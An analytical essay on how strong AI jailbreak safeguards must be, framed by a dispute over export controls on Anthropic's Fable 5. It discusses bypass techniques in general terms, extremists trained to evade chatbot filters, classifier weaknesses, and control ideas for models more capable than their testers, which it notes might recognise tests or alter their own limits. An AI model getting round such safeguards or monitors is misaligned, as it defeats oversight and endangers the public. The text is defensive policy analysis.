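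Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) called it a minor bypass and added that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

An attacker would therefore have gained nothing from these particular answers. But results on easy tasks can't show how well a technique would work on hard ones. The more serious worry was that the same technique might get Fable to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no such ability, and it was in a good position to know, but the comparison with weaker models doesn't establish this by itself.

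The exploit demonstration also casts doubt on Moussouris's claim that nothing went wrong. A later guide to Fable's classifiers lists exploit development among the high-risk uses Anthropic expects to block. The safeguards should therefore have stopped at least one answer in the report, even if an attacker could easily have got it elsewhere.

### What the government asked for

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The best evidence of what would have satisfied the government is therefore officials' statements, which didn't all describe the same demand.

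David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the narrowest version of the demand. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote on X that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or pull the model. He said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once the company patched the flaw. Anthropic could meet this demand by blocking one reported technique.

Herrera and Nolan also mention press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. This is the absolute standard, and no current developer can show that its guardrails meet it.

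Another official described a different condition in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that Fable had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This condition concerns the possible targets rather than the model, since a jailbreak would do less harm to stronger systems even if it were just as easy to find.

The narrow version, a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models, has the best support. Sacks gave it publicly, Herrera and Nolan describe the same choice, and the government lifted the controls after Anthropic had made a fix. The demand for perfect guardrails comes second-hand from unnamed officials. Some of them may have meant it literally, or they may have been loosely describing what Sacks stated more precisely.

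Anthropic publicly argued against the stricter version, writing that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the rule to everyone. That would follow if any jailbreak were grounds for a recall, but not if developers could keep a model available by fixing reported jailbreaks. Still, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes, and the company announced its fix 18 days later, so a demand for a fix by that deadline may in practice have been a demand to withdraw the model.

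Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

Some officials mainly objected to how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. A senior official made a similar complaint in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's point that weaker models could do the same was relevant to the risk, but officials who believed they were reporting a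 security threat may have heard it as a refusal to act.

### The NSA and the abilities behind the safeguards

The government was also worried about the underlying model. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. Anthropic had also damaged trust by giving access to an earlier Mythos model to about 50 organisations that were not on the administration's approved list of 111.

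Tom's Hardware covered a report that Mythos had broken into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within a few hours in a red-team test. If the report is accurate, it is evidence of what the model can do without Fable's safeguards, but not of how easily anyone could bypass them. The model's capability still affects how often the safeguards can be allowed to fail, because if a successful attack would do a hundred times as much damage, it must be a hundred times less likely for the expected harm to stay the same.

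An official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This may explain why Anthropic's weaker models stayed available even though they were easier to jailbreak. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security firm 0DIN worked on Fable on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The shutdown interrupted the testing, so 11 is a minimum, and a count doesn't show how much harm each jailbreak could do. The figures refute an absolute claim that Fable can't be jailbroken, but they also suggest that it resisted known attacks much better than its predecessors.

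Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (S&P Global, 2026). Other agencies hadn't reviewed the order, and Kessler said the law didn't require such a review for a letter of this type.

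### The security specialists' letter

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. SC Media counted 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current or former heads of security. The signatories agreed that models like Mythos are good at hacking but denied that they are "uniquely good" at it. They argued that the jailbreak had only enabled a secure code review, which other models could also perform, and that defenders needed AI to find flaws before their adversaries did. They wanted any restrictions to be based on scientific evidence and a democratic process.

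Stamos had reviewed the research and reported "some valid findings but no unique capabilities" that could justify the government's reaction, according to TechSpot. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't yet read the report. The number of signatures is therefore better evidence of what security specialists think about such controls in general than of how serious this jailbreak was.

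The letter also went further than Anthropic, which describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the controls, criticised some signatories for playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat.

The signatories' argument about defence is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how good Mythos is. A request to fix open-source code can look the same whether it comes from a maintainer or someone planning an attack, so a classifier that blocks all such requests will block the maintainer too. Moussouris predicted that any attempt to remove the behaviour would only make the model worse for defenders.

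### The settlement

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, after a Commerce Department review, it lifted the controls on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access to Fable began returning the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

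Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company said that in the remaining cases the model might give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure isn't an absolute guarantee, even for this one technique. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 69 times would have an even chance of getting at least one answer. An attacker who adapts the technique to the new classifier might do better, and the figure doesn't cover that.

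The fix may also have done little to keep users from finding the flaws in the report. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. The classifier reduces the risk mainly if the technique would also have worked on flaws that are too difficult for Opus 4.8 to find.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but didn't give a rate. Because almost all requests are harmless, even a low rate can affect many people. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a classifier flags 99% of those requests and 2% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would flag 99 of the 100 hostile ones and about 20,000 harmless ones.

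In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that this was the harm she had predicted, and that most of the organisations that need the help will never qualify for Mythos. These organisations still get an answer from Opus 4.8, so they lose the difference between the two models, which could matter a great deal for the hardest flaws.

CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is fair, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards on the model the government had restricted. But Anthropic's summary doesn't specify what kind of attacker CAISI had in mind.

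Anthropic also committed to giving the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, assigning staff to work with government testers, reporting significant jailbreaks quickly, and providing computing power for joint research. A new team will monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock.

The outcome reflects an attacker-relative standard. The government let Fable return while Anthropic still said that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible and that it expected people to find more jailbreaks. Officials couldn't have allowed its return if they had required guardrails that nobody could bypass.

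As Anthropic describes it, the settlement leaves most of the standard undefined, including which attackers Fable must resist, what budget they have and how often they may succeed. The commitments are mainly to find and fix weaknesses quickly. That is sensible for a model the developer can update at any time, but other companies can't tell from it which jailbreak would lead to a similar letter.

The classifier may not have been the deciding factor. The government lifted the controls around when the official quoted by Axios had expected it to finish strengthening its own systems. Kessler also warned that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if companies don't follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order, which lets developers share models with the government before release. A developer might reasonably conclude that the government cares more about early cooperation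 than about any particular level of robustness.

### Disagreement over what counts as a jailbreak

A well-known jailbreaker called Pliny also claimed to have bypassed Fable in June. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable and that others contained publicly available information. Anthropic said a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities.

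This definition focuses on the outcomes that matter most, but it also makes Anthropic's record look better, because a bypass that yields only harmless answers no longer counts. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable. FAR.AI didn't find one in its July test either, though it used only attacks fixed in advance.

### Anthropic's severity scale

After Fable's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks used for hacking, on which it had been working with Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

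| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn a known jailbreak into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
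| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

The sum of the scores determines an initial level. Assessors may raise that level, for example if the jailbreak revealed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

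Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software; the flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, would have been severe. A jailbreak with the same result today is CJS-0, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

If, as Anthropic says, weaker models could match Amazon's findings, those findings would also be CJS-0. The jailbreak that led to Fable's suspension would then get the lowest rating on a scale that Anthropic helped to write after the dispute. That is a good reason to let someone else apply the scale, though it doesn't make the scale wrong. An assessor has to judge which tools are "widely available" and whether their results are as good as the jailbroken model's. A developer that is too generous to itself at this step can end the assessment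 before the rule against lowering a score applies. CAISI could make the comparison instead.

Comparing a jailbreak with today's tools is a sensible way to decide what to fix first. If every scanner finds Log4Shell, stopping Fable from finding it protects hardly anyone. But the comparison can hide a rise in total risk. Suppose two companies release equally capable models and someone jailbreaks both. Neither jailbreak gives attackers any ability that the other doesn't, so both could score zero on this comparison, even though attackers would lose those abilities if both companies fixed their models.

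Log4Shell is also a convenient example because defenders know about the flaw and can detect it. In other cases, the baseline may rise because attackers have acquired a better tool while most organisations have repaired nothing. Capability gain could still be zero, even though the danger would have grown.

Fable's classifiers use the same moving baseline. Anthropic designed them to block the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and it treats finding the rest as low-risk. As rival models improve, Fable may therefore help find increasingly serious flaws without any change in the policy.

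A second score, measured against the tools of a fixed year, as Anthropic already suggests for novel weapons, would show this drift. Engineers could still use the score against current tools to decide which jailbreak to fix first. The fixed-year score would help a government judge whether the whole generation of models had become too dangerous to leave on sale.

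## The arguments for each standard

Claude Fable 5 returned to the market without any agreement on how well a model's safeguards have to work. People who favour an attacker-relative standard can argue as follows:

1. No developer can make a useful model that resists every attacker.
2. How much harm a model does depends on who would misuse it and what else they could use.
3. Stricter safeguards block more legitimate work.
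4. Developers should therefore have to stop realistic attackers, but not every possible one.

### Planning for realistic attackers

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The impossibility theorems don't cover commercial products, so someone may still invent a much better safeguard. Some researchers have also become more hopeful. The Cognitive Revolution, for example, describes Adam Gleave of FAR.AI as having been fairly pessimistic about defences until recently. But a developer deciding whether to release a model has to use the safeguards available at the time, so the premise only needs to be true then.

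In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that some misuse doesn't require a jailbreak. A phishing email that urges someone to open an attachment before a deadline looks like any other work email. The harm is in the attachment, which the attacker doesn't have to show the model. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Similarly, an attacker who wants to spread disinformation can ask a model to summarise true news stories and add misleading context afterwards.

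Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse, such as email scanners, belong outside the model, where attackers use what it produces. They also want evaluators to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that from existing models and other tools. They reported that, by this measure, open models added little risk in finding software flaws but a substantial amount in producing sexual images of people without their consent. The finding about software flaws is more than two years old and predates models like Mythos 5, so it is no longer reliable, but the method still makes sense.

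Older safety engineering also depends on context. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. People who work on the safety of leading AI models typically don't limit themselves to a particular use.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. Their argument is also weaker for an AI agent that carries out a whole attack, because the agent sees the attachment as well as the email. The attacker could divide the work among several accounts, but this takes more skill and effort, which an attacker-relative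 claim can take into account.

Stricter safeguards also block more harmless requests. Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but don't look clearly safe. The company made this margin larger than for earlier models, and acknowledges that the margin includes many harmless uses it would prefer to allow.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is hostile, and a stricter setting blocks 99% of hostile requests instead of 95%, but also 3% of innocent ones instead of 0.5%. In every million requests, the stricter setting would stop four more hostile ones and block about 25,000 more innocent ones. It would be well worth using if each hostile request had a real chance of starting a pandemic, but not if the hostile requests were for spam.

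Developers can reduce this drawback by giving vetted users wider access. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, recommends this for scientists, with extra oversight. But as Moussouris argued about Mythos 5, most organisations that need the help will never qualify.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier has a more general objection to strict standards. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), he complains that people who plan for the worst case consider a proposal's harms but not its benefits, and expect its supporters to prove that disaster is impossible. Such reasoning can also support opposite conclusions. A nuclear power plant might melt down, but without it society might run short of power and collapse. Similarly, a model that is good at hacking might help a criminal, but withholding it might leave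 a flaw in a hospital's computer systems that the model would have found.

Schneier also writes that anyone who proposes a change should have to justify it over the status quo. Releasing a new model is a change, so on this view the developer has to justify releasing it, though without having to prove something that can't be proved.

### Security mindset

People who favour an absolute standard, or a near-absolute one that tolerates only a tiny chance of success by anyone, can offer an argument of their own:

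1. Attackers adapt to whatever the developer has tested.
2. One person can pay to find a jailbreak and then share it with many others.
3. AI is making attackers more capable.
4. Nobody can recall a model's weights after release.
5. A single success may be catastrophic.
6. Developers gain by assuming a weak attacker.
7. Developers should therefore release a model only if it would resist every attacker, or very nearly so.

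Adaptive attacks have beaten most of the published defences that researchers tried them on. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares current safety training to the cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders in computer security.

Security specialists value the habit of looking for ways a system could fail. *The Security Mindset* (Schneier on Security, 2008) gives the example of a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering live ants. Schneier's friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named.

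Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) that thinking up attacks is the easier half of the security mindset. Suppose a programmer worries that someone will read the file that holds users' passwords. A programmer with "ordinary paranoia" encrypts the file and hides the key. One with the full security mindset asks why the computer needs to store the passwords at all. It could instead run each password through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, and store the result. The computer can check a password by repeating the calculation, but a thief who reads the file can't log in with what it contains. The system is safer because it no longer depends on the assumption that nobody will read the file.

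Yudkowsky also explains why random testing can miss so many failures. A system that accepts a kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ of them made it misbehave, a program that tried a billion random inputs a second wouldn't find one before the end of the universe. An attacker who understood the system might find one quickly.

By this reasoning, a developer that trains its classifier to block each reported jailbreak is still hiding the key. Filtering dangerous text out of the training data is closer to using a one-way function, because safety then depends less on whether the model refuses. But the developer has to assume that attackers won't supply the missing text.

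Security mindset doesn't provide absolute security either. Yudkowsky accepts that a user might still choose "password" as a password, and claims only that the mindset gives "a chance that your system takes longer than 24 hours to break". He also suggests replacing "nobody can guess the password" with statements that people can check, such as that every password is as hard to guess as the results of 50 coin tosses, and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. Fifty coin tosses have about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ possible results, so a trillion guesses would succeed less than 0.1% of the time.

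This is an attacker-relative claim with an attack budget, and Yudkowsky then asks why anyone should believe the budget. He answers that the system rejects guesses less than a second apart, and that the attacker gives up within a month and uses fewer than 300,000 connections at once. These limits allow about 780 billion guesses. His essay therefore supports examining the assumptions behind a claim more than it supports insisting on an absolute claim.

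### Shared costs, high stakes and incentives

A jailbreak that costs $50,000 to find costs only $50 each if 1,000 people share the bill. In general, each person pays

F/n + c

where F is the cost of finding the jailbreak, n is the number of people who share it, and c is the cost of using it. When n is large, only c matters much. So it may be true that nobody with $500 can find a jailbreak, even though people with $500 are using one.

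Violent groups already share this kind of knowledge. The researcher Antonia Jülich interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. The Decoder reports that, according to her study, ISIS had trained commanders to bypass chatbots' safety filters. ASIS International adds that ISIS also provided encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions and that, according to the study, similar training had likely reached other ISIS affiliates.

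Sharing a jailbreak also makes the developer more likely to discover it. If ten people a day buy a $50,000 jailbreak and the developer blocks it after a week, only 70 people share the cost, and each pays about $714. But to block a jailbreak, the developer has to hear about it and act. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons, but their confidentiality agreements may prevent a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. A jailbreak that circulates only within a closed group may go unreported for years.

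AI also reduces the skill that attackers need. In *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, Klempner (2026) argues that lack of ability has historically limited mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motivation has, and that leading models are beginning to change this. Defenders can use the same models to find jailbreaks and repair software, so it isn't clear which side gains more. Even so, a threat model based on what a novice could do last year may be out of date. This is a good reason to revise threat models often, but it doesn't mean that developers must plan for every attacker.

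A stronger reason to be strict is that nobody can recall released weights. Supporters of open models can reply that an old model becomes less dangerous as people fix the software flaws it can find. This is plausible for hacking but much less so for biological weapons, because a pathogen doesn't become harmless when a newer model comes out.

The possible size of the harm matters even for a model that the developer can withdraw. Suppose a successful attack would kill a million people, and 100 people a year attempt one. To keep expected deaths below one a year, each attempt must have less than a one in 100 million chance of success. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about 300 million attempts, all of them failures. In practice, an attacker-relative standard this strict is almost the same as an absolute one.

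This calculation doesn't treat disaster as certain, so Schneier's criticism of worst-case thinking doesn't apply to it. A better objection is that someone who jailbreaks a model still has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and spread the disease. Because they may fail at any of these stages, the safeguards alone don't have to achieve one in 100 million. But this objection depends on an estimate of how often attackers would fail at the later stages, and better models may make those stages easier.

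Developers also have reasons to assume a weak attacker, since their products then look safer and cost less to protect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers grade the severity of the jailbreaks outsiders report, often by unpublished rules, while boasting about how well their models withstand red teams. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar problem with testing. A company has a reason not to build the most powerful hacking system it can from its own model, because it might then have to admit that it is selling something dangerous.

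An absolute standard could make this worse. If any jailbreak could force a model off the market, developers would have even less reason to look for one. Under either standard, it would help more to have someone other than the developer choose the attacker and grade the results.

### Whether to release an imperfect model

People can believe that no safeguard is perfect and still think that nobody should release a model with imperfect safeguards. For example, an engineer might refuse to build a dam above a city because she is sure that no dam on the fault line there could be completely safe.

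Yudkowsky describes a similar case in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to his first essay. A company is developing drones that buy and sell goods, and its head isn't worried that people might trick the drones into giving money away. The security expert in the dialogue thinks the world would be better off without the company, but never claims that a perfectly secure drone is possible.

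Perfect safeguards are unavailable, but that doesn't settle which standard to use. During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, but someone who thinks those releases are too dangerous would welcome that. To answer them, supporters of an attacker-relative standard have to show that releasing an imperfect model does more good than harm.

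Many products are worth releasing despite their flaws. A reader of the drone dialogue who had worked in fraud prevention commented that companies accept some fraud every year because it is a tiny fraction of their costs. Yudkowsky's expert accepts that it may be best to fix flaws as they appear in a product that holds no money or valuable data and can't injure anyone. Even the drones might be tolerable if they carried so little cash that the company could always repay its customers. But nobody can repay the victims of a pandemic, so the case for releasing an imperfect model is much weaker if it could help cause one.

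*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that assuring safety would require SL5, RAND's highest security level, but that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt it alone, partly because less safe companies are rushing ahead. A strict standard therefore makes more sense if every developer has to meet it.

### Intermediate standards

A developer could avoid choosing between these positions by fixing the attacker's access and assuming the worst about everything else. For example, it could assume that attackers have unlimited skill and money but can use only the chat window. Shannon's proof that the one-time pad is secure makes the same kind of assumption about the eavesdropper. Under this standard, developers can't pass a test by assuming an incompetent attacker. But probably no current chat model would withstand unlimited attempts, so testers would have to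 set a generous but finite budget. The result also wouldn't apply to attackers who get more access, for instance by stealing the weights.

Another option is a floor that every model must meet, such as FAR.AI's Minimal Standard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker whose requests one model refuses will probably try others. Suppose four models would serve the attacker equally well, and breaking them costs $58, $278, $14,200 and $14,200. The attacker would pay $58. Making the two strongest models ten times harder to break wouldn't change that, but making the two weakest as hard to break as the strongest are now would raise the price to $14,200. A floor helps less if one model is far more capable than the rest, because an attacker who needs that model can't switch. Meeting the floor also doesn't show how well a model would resist an expert.

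Developers could also put an expiry date on their claims. Suppose the cheapest jailbreak for a model costs $16,000, the price halves every six months, and the developer considers anything above $5,000 acceptable. The claim would then hold for about ten months. It should lapse sooner if someone publishes a better attack. *Towards a Common Standard* recommends that developers specify how their safeguards will strengthen as models give more help with biology, and report how they reassess them after new findings. An expiry date is useful only if the developer must then repeat the tests, restrict access or withdraw the claim.

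Finally, a developer could require a margin above the strongest attack anyone has seen, as engineers might build a bridge for 10-tonne lorries to hold 30 tonnes. A margin works well against attackers who put more effort into known methods, but less well against new methods. AISI's expert broke one system about 40 times faster than a later one, largely because of a public weakness, so publishing a single attack could eliminate a tenfold margin.

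### Three cases

The table applies each standard to a chat service with monitoring, an open-weight release, and a model more capable than its testers.

| Standard | Chat service with monitoring | Open-weight release | Model more capable than its testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker-relative | Developer can test it and repair failures | Must include fine-tuning and future methods | No human red team is strong enough to test it |
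| Absolute | No current service is known to meet it | Might be met if the ability is absent and too hard to teach | Testing can't establish it |
| Worst case within fixed access | Very strict unless attempts are limited | Useful if it includes fine-tuning | Useful if the developer can limit what the model does |
| Minimum floor | Stops cheap attacks | Weak, because attackers can remove safeguards | A pass shows little |
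| Expiry date | Developer can renew the claim or restrict access | The claim expires but the weights remain | New abilities may appear before the date |
| Margin above strongest attack | Gives the developer time for repairs | Has to last as long as the copies do | Testers can't tell how large it is |

For the chat service, an attacker-relative claim with an expiry date works best, together with a minimum standard. Monitoring helps because an account's requests reveal more together than any one does alone. If each harmful request independently has a 5% chance of looking suspicious, the developer will probably miss any particular one but has a 99.4% chance of noticing at least one out of a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor consider monitoring far easier than building safety into the model, though they found little reliable evidence of how well it worked. Monitoring also comes too late if the attacker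 can do great harm within hours. For abilities that dangerous, the developer should block the whole subject or limit it to vetted users.

The developer of an open-weight model should assume that attackers will fine-tune it and that doing so will become cheaper. If giving the model a dangerous ability costs $10 million today and the cost halves every year, it will cost about $310,000 in five years and less than $10,000 in ten. A near-absolute standard is reasonable for abilities that could be used to kill thousands of people, because the developer could not correct a mistake afterwards, but it would be excessive for spam.

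Clymer and colleagues mention another argument for open models but leave it out of their safety case. Open models might make society more resilient, for example by helping people repair critical infrastructure, and this might make releasing them safe on balance even if some people misuse them. The argument is a serious one when the risk is hacking, but its supporters need to show that defenders would finish the repairs before attackers used the flaws.

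The hardest case is a model more capable than its testers. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* warns that an AI system smarter than people may pursue its aims in ways they didn't foresee. A red team has to be at least as capable as the attacker, and no human team can meet that requirement when the attacker is such a model.

One objection is that the model may not be an attacker. A training process isn't trying to outwit anyone, and if it produces a model with no harmful goals, there is no opponent to defend against. But the developer would need good evidence that the model had no such goals, which is hard to get from a model that recognises tests.

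In a 2017 essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky recommends designs that stay safe however capable the system turns out to be. For example, the system could pause for a programmer to check it whenever it improves by more than a set amount. It could also use only methods an operator has approved, so that safety doesn't depend on someone pressing a stop button in time.

This standard considers the worst a model could do with fixed access. Suppose a company lets a model spend up to $1,000 a day through a payment system that the model can't alter. However clever the model is, it can't spend more than that. People can inspect the payment system even if they can't understand the model, although the guarantee fails if the model finds a way to change the limit. A developer that can neither restrict a model in some such way nor test it against an equally capable opponent doesn't have enough evidence to release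 it.
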